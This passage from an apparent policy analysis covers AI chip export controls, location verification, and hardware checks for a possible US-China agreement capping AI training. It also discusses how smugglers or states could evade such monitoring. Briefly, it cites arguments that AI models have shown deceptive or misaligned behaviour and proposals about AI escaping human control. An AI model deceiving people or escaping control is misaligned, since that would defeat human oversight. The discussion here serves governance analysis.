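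On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defence package. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that Scott's was the final approval needed from congressional leaders. As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. But Congress could still drop it from the package, as it did with the Gain AI Act in 2025 after Nvidia led a lobbying effort against that measure with White House backing.

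### Objections to the Act

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, and a company that knows the date can fill its racks beforehand. The dummy servers in the Super Micro-linked case show how a company with time to prepare can deceive inspectors. The wording allows Commerce to require surprise visits, since periodic inspections can still be unannounced, and scheduled visits are hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of reliable verification. But nothing compels Commerce to do so, so the quality of the audits will depend on a rule it has yet to write.

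It is also unclear who would carry out the inspections. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to add the equivalent of ten full-time staff to BIS, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. These staff would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That would leave them little time to visit foreign data centres, so exporters or outside auditors would probably have to do most of the inspections.

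The Congressional Budget Office also found that the Act's mandates on private firms would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. The office counted only the cost of supplying information to Commerce. It left out the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because exporters already need licences for these chips and federal law does not treat new licence conditions as mandates. Estimates from IAPS and CSIS suggest that software pings would be cheap, but frequent audits at hundreds of sites would cost much more.

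The larger worry for exporters is lost sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

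The satellite precedent is relevant, but the 1998 law made the whole product subject to munitions rules, while the Chip Security Act adds a check to chips that already need a licence. Huawei's figures are also weak evidence against location checks, because they come from China, where the United States already blocks sales of Nvidia's best chips. A customer in Malaysia or the Gulf who chose Huawei because Nvidia's chips reported their location would be better evidence, but the article gives no such case.

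CAIS Action Fund answers that verification could increase exports, because a government that can track chips has less reason to keep them out of whole regions. The June text gives this argument limited support by asking Commerce to recommend looser rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. But exporters would bear the cost immediately and get the looser rules only if Commerce later adopted them. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other findings, it concluded that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

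The industry is divided over the Act. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which some companies rejected the claim that the Act would harm sales abroad. Senator Cotton's office, which backs the Senate version, concedes in a letter that "no tool is foolproof" but argues that better tools would still help.

### The November rule on remote access

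BIS could not use any of these mechanisms to find out who is renting the Malaysian company's chips. It tries to control who rents them through the licences that sellers need, under the rule that took effect on 19 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. But the practice it addresses was already well known from cases such as ByteDance's use of chips in Malaysia.

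The rule measures capacity in units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it about 16,000 units. The limit is 12 million units, which is about 750 H100s or fewer than 375 B200s.

As Holland & Knight explains, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides more than this amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The table applies the limit to the Malaysian site, assuming that all its chips are H100s.

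| Chips rented to Chinese companies | Processing performance | What a location check finds | Over the remote-access limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 million units | All 10,000 in Malaysia | No |
| 1,000 | 16 million units | All 10,000 in Malaysia | Yes |
| 6,000 | 96 million units | All 10,000 in Malaysia | Yes |

If one Chinese company rented all 6,000, a second control would apply. BIS says its licence requirement for chips supplied "for" a Chinese company has always covered cases where that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. It advises firms that read the requirement more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily.

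The rule depends on what the seller knows, so the seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew. A customer based elsewhere also counts if it is training a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Kasanmascheff notes that the data centre's operator can also need a licence if it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company.

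These checks can miss violations that a location check would catch, and vice versa. If the Malaysian company had sold 500 chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, its customer records might look in order, but pings would show 500 chips missing. If it had rented 1,000 chips to a Singapore firm that hid its Chinese owner, the pings would show nothing wrong, and only a good investigation of the customer would reveal the breach.

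The limit also allows substantial work. Suppose a Chinese company rented 750 H100s for training and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, which is about 10^15 operations a second per chip. In a year they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, close to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. BIS adds linked data centres together, so a company could not avoid the limit by splitting a larger order between sites that operate as a single pool. But a company that rented 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators and connected them itself would be hard to catch, since each operator would see only its own share.

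Besides this worldwide limit, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to certain countries, whatever their use. These include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-related recipients. The United Arab Emirates has its own requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Under the first exception, an American cloud firm might install 10,000 chips in Johor, Malaysia, without the country licence, but its supplier would still need a licence if it knew the firm was renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer.

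The remote-access limit has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users. It applies only if the chips do nothing else and someone files a report online. ByteDance could presumably use this exception for the software that picks videos on TikTok. But neither a location check nor a customer's name would show whether the same chips were also training a general-purpose model.

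The rule also now requires foundries and packaging firms to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS had not already approved.

### Foster's licensing bill

The Chip Security Act would reveal that 500 chips had gone missing but would not stop them from running. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. This would restore the half of his original plan that the 2025 bill left out. He will be in a stronger position to pursue it as a member of the new House majority.

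A check at start-up would suit this purpose fairly well, because smugglers have to switch a server off to ship it. How well it would stop them depends on details Foster has yet to publish, such as who would sign the licences, whether a chip could reuse an old licence, and whether the bill would cover chips customers already own.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law this month and Commerce uses the full year, its mechanisms may produce little information before 2028. If Congress voted on licensing in 2027, it would not yet know how many chips go missing once someone is checking, or how often the checks wrongly flag honest owners. The rate of wrong flags matters especially for licensing, because an error that now leads to a phone call could then shut down a working chip.

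## Hardware checks for an international agreement on AI

Under the Chip Security Act, one government would check on companies that need its permission to buy chips. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each government would have to check on the other, acting as the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for its rival's.

### When the prover is a state

BIS can fine the Malaysian company or cut off its supply, and the company won't spend more on cheating than the smuggled chips are worth. A state has much more money and perhaps more to gain from cheating. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. They want mechanisms that would, for example, make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, though they think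 weaker ones could help when combined.

A state can also order its companies to file matching false records, and it can imprison informants. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting a violation from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 people reports it falls from over 99% to 39%.

The prover also has reason to fear the verifier. An inspector who can read the code for a training run can steal it, and a monitoring device could secretly send out a model's weights. Evidence about where chips are is less sensitive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a list of data centres is of little direct use to a competitor. Such a list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

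Finally, neither side can rely on the other's chips. Beijing would worry that Nvidia had given American intelligence a way to forge its chips' certificates, and Washington would worry that Huawei had done the same for Chinese intelligence.

### Checking a cap on training

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^27 operations to train a model. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so breaking the cap would take about 80,000 H100s running for a year. If China declared chips equal to two million H100s, roughly its total capacity on Epoch AI's figures, it could break the cap with 4% of its declared chips or with the equivalent of 80,000 undeclared H100s.

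The table adapts the way Baker and colleagues divide up the problem.

| What the American verifier must establish | Main evidence | Does custody evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are at the declared sites | Register, inspections, timed replies | Yes |
| Few chips are undeclared | Factory and trade records, intelligence, informants | Partly |
| The declared chips did only the reported work | Network and power records, re-running samples of the work | No |
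| The reported work obeys the cap | Arithmetic on the reported training runs | No |

Checking that the declared chips are present is fairly easy. If 2% were missing, about 150 random checks would probably reveal that at least one was missing, as at the Malaysian site. The sampled chips might be in 100 different buildings, but two governments could afford the visits.

The arithmetic is also easy once the verifier can trust the report. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for every token (a piece of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, less than a fifth of the cap.

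Undeclared chips are much harder. The verifier can estimate

undeclared chips = chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips declared.

But 80,000 is small compared with the errors in these numbers. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the chips smuggled into China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If China declared 300,000 of them, American officials couldn't tell whether that was nearly all of them or less than a fifth.

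Future chips are easier to follow, because governments could track them from the factory, as Shavit proposed. That would keep the uncertainty from growing, but it wouldn't find chips already hidden. Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centres would reliably find those, unless the agreement covered only very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips. But a government could keep each site below that size by dividing 80,000 chips among 20 connected buildings.

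Even perfect custody evidence would not rule out the violation in the third row of the table, because all two million chips could be in their racks while 4% of them were used for a secret model. The verifier also has to consider the rows together because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, small violations can add up. Here, 40,000 hidden chips plus 2% of the declared ones would be enough to break the cap.

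### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to work out how states could check compliance with rules on large AI projects. They describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could in principle check compliance with every part of a rule without relying on the other layers.

- *On-chip features* would have each AI chip sign a record of the work it did.
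- *Network taps* would copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that analysts could compare it with the declared work.
- *Analog sensors* would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, while trusted computers re-ran samples of the declared work.
- *Whistleblower programmes* would protect and reward staff who reported violations.
- *Interviews* would let inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
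- *National intelligence* would look for violations without the other side's help.

Having several layers helps because they have different weaknesses. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge its records, but the power meter would still show that the chip was busy.

None of the technical layers is ready, and the sample cap shows how precise they would need to be. Suppose sensors measure a country's power use perfectly, but analysts can predict the power needed for the declared work only to within 10%. Across two million chips, that error could hide the work of 200,000, more than twice the number needed to break the cap. Baker and colleagues list predicting power use from declared work among the unsolved problems. Power readings might still expose a site falsely declared idle.

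A fixed cap also becomes harder to check as countries buy more chips. With 20 million H100-equivalents, using just 0.4% of them would be enough to break the cap. Baker and colleagues accept that no system can hold AI below a fixed amount of computing for ever. They think verification should be used to oversee the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences before others catch up.

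### Starting with inspections and separate devices

On-chip features would give the most direct view of what a chip is computing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would withstand attacks by a state. According to an Intel report they cite, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security technologies that Intel and AMD use for such purposes. An update can't repair a flaw in the circuits, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

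A separate device avoids some of these problems. It can be much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers don't have to trade security for speed. The two governments could design it together, publish the design and take random samples apart. They could also attach it to chips already in use.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by estimating how long each mechanism would take. They think governments could set up a chip register and inspections in less than a year and jointly monitored gates at data centres in less than two, but that ping-based location verification would take two to four years. Nvidia already says that such location checks are feasible. Scher and Thiergart, however, were writing in November 2024 about an adversary with the resources to attack the keys in the chips, so the checks can be nearly ready for use against smugglers and still be years away from use against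 a state.

Their general argument is that access can often replace technology. If inspectors may enter a building and install cameras, they don't need the chips to report their own location. The drawback is political, since each government would have to let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

Access can even help establish what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing them into pods of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. A pod could still run a model that answers questions in text, because text takes little bandwidth. But it couldn't do much for a large training run, in which groups of chips have to exchange huge sets of corrections to the model.

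For example, a connection that carries one megabyte a second can transmit more than 100,000 words of text each second. A set of corrections for a model with 500 billion parameters is about a million megabytes and would take nearly 12 days to send over this connection. One pod of H100s working alone would need about 620 years to reach the cap.

This design makes custody evidence much more useful, because inspectors can check cables and count chips without seeing any code. But the slow connection might rule out lawful work with images and video. A cheater could also compress the corrections 100-fold and send them in under three hours, so negotiators would have to account for compression when setting the limit. Guards would have to stop people from carrying the data between pods on a portable drive.

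### Cankaya's system without a trusted chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a more ambitious system that would identify each piece of AI work on the monitored hardware. Cankaya, who works with Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants it to work with existing chips and without requiring a processor that both sides trust. If a Chinese data centre were being inspected, the system would work roughly as follows.

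1. A user's request and the model's answer pass through a network tap on the cable that connects a group of servers to the outside.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the American verifier. The Chinese operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers at the site.
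4. These computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, run the model again on the same request and compare the answers.
5. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the check succeeded.

The operator can't invent innocent traffic afterwards, because it wouldn't match the hashes that the verifier already has.

The auditing computers would come from at least three suppliers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and no result would leave until their outputs matched. To check that the American tap wasn't sending out secrets, the operator would get a copy of its output and recompute every hash. The copy would come from an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can examine such a splitter under a microscope, whereas a chip can contain sabotage that even an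 electron microscope would almost certainly miss. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. In the version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* posted for comment, Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. He calculates that another 100 chips could check about 11,000 of them. If every check passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. If all requests took equal computation, 0.028% would be the work of about 56 chips, so sampling would be far more precise than a power reading.

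These figures assume cryptographic checks and a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each check to cost ten times as much. The figures also cover only work that appears in the network traffic. A secret training run inside the group of servers might send out very little, so Cankaya would also compare the recorded work with what the servers could have done in the time. He also suggests that the verifier fill the servers' memory with random data, then ask for parts of it back, to show that no room was left for anything else.

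### Objections to re-running the work

Readers of the version posted for comment objected mainly on performance grounds. Checking an answer by running the model again works best if the same input always gives exactly the same output. One commenter argued that this would require all software in the data centre to behave identically each time, and that operators would have to freeze their software or retest it after each update. By this argument, the monitored chips would become so slow and inconvenient that developers would move their serious work to chips outside the system.

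Cankaya replied that most widely used software for running finished models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. He had tested this himself, and he cited DeepSeek's published code as another example. The commenter accepted the point for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on the one before. This is a serious problem for a cap on training, but the commenter went too far in saying that there is no way to check a sample with little computation. A verifier could re-run a few segments of training between the snapshots Shavit proposed. Baker and colleagues caution that a prover might be able to fake such records, so the verifier would need further tests. Cankaya would probably start with finished models and audit newly trained ones afterwards.

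False alarms are a harder problem. If one check in 1,000 fails because of a technical fault, an honest operator facing 11,000 checks a day would have about 11 failures. A cheater who broke the rules in 0.03% of the work would add about three, too few to notice in a single day. Over a month, the total would be about 430 instead of about 330. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the verifier could say so only if both governments had already agreed on the normal failure rate.

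Cankaya wants testing to establish that rate before anyone relies on the system, and wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a failure, but he leaves the details open. Commenters were most worried about his plan to have AI "inspector agents" judge whether someone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. Checking a cap on training takes less judgement, so it should cause fewer such disputes.

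Another reader pointed out that the system fails if a government can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called chip tracking an important "upstream problem", but he left it out of the design because he thinks its solutions are more political than technical. His system could therefore do a great deal to address the problem in the third row of the table, but it depends on custody evidence from someone else to address the second.

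### How soon the designs could work

Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is less optimistic about the near term. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. This would include installing simple monitoring hardware in data centres and building a data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check secret information without revealing it.

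The two reports differ partly because they assume different amounts of access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and therefore that inspectors can go where they need to. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover even this work. They also assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, so monitoring only the biggest buildings would not be enough.

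| Design | Ready soonest | Takes longer | Hardest remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Taps, sensors and on-chip features (no date) | Securing the devices against a state |
| Scher and Thiergart | Register and inspections, in under a year | Timed location checks, in two to four years | Recognising disguised training without seeing the code |
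| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources, now | Rules on data-centre computing, in about five years | Proving what a computation did without exposing secrets |
| Cankaya | Checks on finished models, in weeks or months | Checks on training (no date) | Telling cheating from technical faults |

Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a target for installing the system once governments want it, and nobody has shown it can be met. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Some parts are already common, such as the network taps that stock exchanges and telephone companies use. But he knows of nobody who has built a fixed-circuit version of the device that would remove hidden signals from the traffic, and engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work on the fastest cables.

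Scher and Thiergart's estimates may be optimistic too. They thought developers could design one form of FlexHEG in one to two years and fit it to existing chips in another, but about a year and a half later developers had produced only demonstrations.

### Whether to wait for political will

One view is that governments have to want an agreement before anyone designs the checks. No device can make a state admit inspectors or reveal its hidden chips. Researchers also don't know which rule they will have to verify. A system for capping training might be of little use if negotiators instead regulated how people use finished models.

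Harack and colleagues argue that the ability to check an agreement can create the will to make one. A government may want both sides to hold back but refuse to do so alone, and without verification it can't tell whether the other side is holding back. Their example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible. The treaty also gives some support to the view that political will makes verification possible, because Soviet leaders had to accept foreign inspectors, which they had long resisted.

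Political will can also arrive suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the rapid international cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an AI disaster made governments willing to cooperate for two years, they could set up inspections in that time but couldn't use a system that still needed five years of work.

Whether work should start before an agreement therefore depends on the mechanism. Inspections can wait for an agreement because they take less than a year to organise. Research on taps and auditing computers needs to start earlier. Records of who made and bought each chip are the simplest mechanism but the most urgent, because every untracked chip adds to the number that a government could later hide. Export enforcement needs the same records, so the United States has a reason to start keeping them even if no treaty follows.

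There is some evidence of political will, but not yet for a cap on training. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

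*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two governments had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The quoted remarks don't mention limits on training or inspections of data centres.

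Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to warn each other of incidents but not to negotiate comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. If he is right, a treaty that depends on American inspectors in Chinese data centres is a long way off.

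The incident channel could still be useful practice. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system that made its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A verification agreement would need similar arrangements for failed checks. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier that finds something ambiguous should first ask for an explanation, and it could do so through the incident channel if that channel already worked.

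## Activation conditions that can be tested

Deferring a control makes sense only if somebody will notice when the reasons for deferring it no longer hold. A usable activation condition needs an observable measure, a threshold, a named party to judge whether it has been met, a deadline for acting and a way to reverse the decision. A promise to act "if smuggling becomes serious" sets no threshold, so officials and exporters can argue for years about what counts as serious.

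Under the condition suggested earlier for the Malaysian site, auditors would count the chips, and if more than 100 were missing, the company would have 60 days to account for them. But the condition set no deadline for BIS to require signed location replies and no end date for that requirement. A fuller version would give BIS 90 days to issue the requirement and would end it after two years unless a new count again found more than 100 chips missing.

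### An export limit that depends on security

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, proposes a rule with most of these parts. It concerned an exemption in the 2025 diffusion rule, since rescinded, that let a company import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. For Malaysia and other places with a higher risk of smuggling, Burga would have cut the limit to 200 unless the chips had a security certificate from BIS. A smuggler with ten shell companies could then have imported 2,000 uncertified chips a year instead of 17,000.

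BIS would judge the applications. It could start certifying chips with location checks 60 days after publishing the rule, and chips that restrict their own performance ten months after publishing it. Exporters would have to report any sign that someone had defeated the security features, and BIS could revoke the certificate.

Burga sets no numerical threshold for security because he thinks BIS would struggle to write precise specifications for features that don't exist yet. BIS would instead judge whether the features are "costly to circumvent". His reason is fair, but chipmakers wouldn't know how much security was enough, and exporters could press a future BIS to certify weak features. Under his proposal, a certificate could never raise the limit above the existing 1,700, so a broken feature wouldn't make smuggling any easier than it is now.

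### If-then commitments and Anthropic's pledge

AI companies have tried similar conditions on themselves. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay its release or development if the protections aren't ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted it.

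His main example is a model that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The threshold is something like a 10% chance that the novice succeeds. If a model reaches it, the developer may release the model only in a form from which a determined user can't extract the advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

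Nobody can measure that ability directly, since the experiment would involve novices making weapons. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on the easy test is unlikely to manage the harder task, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Similarly, it is reassuring if nearly all chips reply, but chips that don't reply may have been smuggled to Shenzhen or may just be in a storeroom. Officials can use easy measures like these to decide when to look harder, but the measures alone are a poor basis for an expensive control.

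Karnofsky argues that such commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks a dangerous ability is decades away loses little by agreeing to act if it appears. Nvidia, which maintains that diversion is insignificant, could accept a condition based on missing chips for the same reason.

The companies could also rewrite their commitments. When Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't provide the required protections. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had warned that voluntary commitments were unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause in case a rival without the same commitment came close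 to building a more capable model.

An escape clause written in advance is better than rewriting the rule later, because outsiders can check whether the clause's conditions have been met. For chip controls, neither the exporter nor the enforcing agency should be able to change the threshold quietly. Congress could set it in statute, or require BIS to publish any change, with reasons, a year before it takes effect. Neither safeguard would protect a provision before it becomes law. The June draft of the Chip Security Act, for example, made the duty to report missing chips optional.

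A company can easily ignore a vaguely worded condition without rewriting it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise from 2020 to pause development if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that AI has since met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause. This is weaker evidence than a real broken promise, because the conditions were chosen with hindsight. But it illustrates the problem with "what looks like", since a company can always reply that the behaviour only looked deceptive.

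### The test-ban treaty's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force only after all 44 listed states have ratified it. That condition is clear, but the states have not met it since signing began in 1996. Eight had still not ratified the treaty when Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, bringing the total to nine.

Requiring every state to ratify makes success unlikely even if each is fairly willing. If each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95^44, or about 10%. The real odds may be worse, because a state can wait for its rival to ratify first.

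But supporters of the treaty set up a commission to check compliance without waiting for it to enter into force. The commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments could likewise build a chip register and timing servers while they argue about when to rely on them. They should avoid a condition such as "once every chipmaking country agrees", because one country could then block the control for decades.

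*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) proposes that national AI safety institutes decide when AI is too close to escaping human control, but it sets no threshold. A reader objected that this put off the crucial details. The objection is right, although naming the institutes early gives them time to develop a measure.

### Five conditions for hardware controls

The five conditions in the table are a synthesis of these precedents and the evidence on chips. No government has adopted them, and the thresholds are only starting points for discussion.

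| Condition | Candidate measure and threshold | Possible judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated need | More than 0.5% of the chips exported in a year are still unaccounted for after 60 days | The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor |
| Cheaper measures fall short | The missing share has not halved after two years of enforcement at the staffing requested for 2027 | The same auditor |
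| Independent adversarial testing | Three outside laboratories cannot defeat the control on 1,000 chips for less than $20,000 per chip | The National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Enough coverage in time | The control will work on 90% of the relevant computing capacity by the date of need | The Commerce Department, from sales records |
| Accountable control of keys and data | No single party can stop lawful chips, outsiders audit every order and data request, and drills restart wrongly stopped chips within 24 hours | An auditor that the buyers' governments accept |

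The count of missing chips could overstate the need for controls. If 10,000 of two million exported chips went missing in a year, that would reach the first threshold, but most of them might be in storerooms or belong to owners who had neglected the paperwork. Auditors should trace a random sample of the missing chips before they decide. The count could also be too low if smugglers used decoys, which only inspections would expose, or bought unregistered chips.

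Better enforcement can increase the number of smuggled chips detected while reducing the total smuggled. Suppose smugglers move 100,000 chips a year and officials detect 25% of them. If new inspectors cut smuggling to 60,000 chips but raise the detection rate to 50%, the number detected rises from 25,000 to 30,000. Anyone who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that the inspectors had failed. The share of chips missing from a register is a better measure, provided the register covers the same kinds of chips throughout.

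Congress could also make the cheaper measures fail by not funding them, so the two-year trial should start only when BIS has filled most of the posts. But opponents of hardware controls could then prevent the condition from ever being met by keeping the posts empty. A deadline, such as the end of 2030, would prevent this by requiring the auditor to decide using whatever evidence existed by then.

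Burga would have chipmakers prove their features' security by hiring independent evaluators, offering rewards for finding flaws and introducing the features gradually. But a chipmaker that picks its own testers may choose lenient ones and give them too little time. Using several laboratories reduces the chance of missing a serious flaw. If each has a 50% chance of finding it, three working independently will all miss it only 12.5% of the time.

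A judge could also wrongly fail a good control by requiring it to withstand a state's attack when it was meant only to make smuggling unprofitable. No off-switch has passed even the less demanding test. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had yet manufactured Petrie's security blocks or the FlexHEG design and tested them against physical attack.

Coverage figures can mislead because smugglers choose which chips to buy. If a location check works on 90% of capacity, they can look for chips in the other 10%. Whoever judges whether the condition is met also has to count all the chips relevant to the control, which for a cap on training include old ones. But requiring 90% coverage could delay a control that would already do some good at 50%.

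Governments could appear to meet the last condition by appointing three signatories that one government can influence, so a drill would be a better test than an organisation chart. The authorities could stop 100 chips by agreement with their owner, have one signatory refuse to help, and time how long the others take to restart them. Requiring every signatory's consent would let any one of them block a restart, just as the nuclear test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until every state on a specified list ratifies it.

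Location pings don't have to meet all five conditions to the same standard, because they are themselves one of the cheaper measures and can't stop a chip from running. The main questions are whether someone can spoof them and who sees the location records.

### When a control is worth deploying

Even if a control meets the conditions, it may not be worth what it costs. The earlier rule for building a feature early assumed that the control would work perfectly. With s for the share of the loss it would actually prevent, a control is worth deploying if

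p × L × s > C + H,

where p is now the probability of a serious violation over some period, and L, C and H are still the loss, the cost of the control and the expected harm from it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance over five years of smuggling that would cause a $2 billion loss, and that pings would prevent 30% of that loss. The expected benefit is 0.5 × $2 billion × 0.3, or $300 million. At the top of CSIS's range, the timing servers would cost about $60 million over five years. False alarms and leaked location records add an assumed $10 million. The expected benefit exceeds the $70 million total cost, so the pings would be worth deploying.

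Now suppose the government also puts off-switches into two million chips, which raises the share of the loss prevented from 30% to 60%. Only the extra 30 percentage points, again worth $300 million, count as the off-switches' benefit. The circuits and the licensing system cost $200 million. If each chip earns $2 an hour, a mistake or attack that stopped all of them for 30 days would cost $2.88 billion. A 10% chance of such a shutdown adds $288 million in expected harm. The total of $488 million exceeds the $300 million benefit, so the off-switches aren't worth deploying.

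The next table shows what happens when the inputs change. Each cell compares the expected benefit with the cost plus expected harm.

| Change to the example | Pings | Off-switches added to pings |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300m against $70m: deploy | $300m against $488m: don't deploy |
| Violation half as likely | $150m against $70m: deploy | $150m against $488m: don't deploy |
| Half as likely, and each control prevents half as much | $75m against $70m: barely deploy | $75m against $488m: don't deploy |
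| Loss of $10 billion | $1,500m against $70m: deploy | $1,500m against $488m: deploy |
| Chance of a shutdown is 1% | $300m against $70m: deploy | $300m against $229m: deploy |

The two controls have the same expected benefit in the original example, but deploying the off-switches requires much stronger evidence. Pings are worth deploying if the chance of a serious violation is above about 12%, while the off-switches are worth deploying only if it is above 81%.

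The result for the off-switches also depends on the chance of a shutdown, which nobody knows. With the other inputs unchanged, the switches are worthwhile only if that chance is below about 3.5%. Independent attacks on the hardware and drills with the signing keys are the best ways to learn whether the true figure is nearer 1% or 10%. A similar error in estimating the harm from pings would matter much less, because pings can't shut anything down.

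Slowing a chip instead of shutting it down substantially reduces the harm from a mistake only if the chip keeps much of its performance. Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance, so mistakenly slowing it would do almost as much harm as shutting it down. If the chips kept half their performance, the expected harm in the example would fall to $144 million. But the total of $344 million would still exceed the benefit, and smuggled chips would also keep half their performance.

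The calculation leaves out the value of keeping options open. When the result is close, that value favours a trial of pings, which BIS could end quickly, and more research on off-switches.

### How early a trigger has to fire

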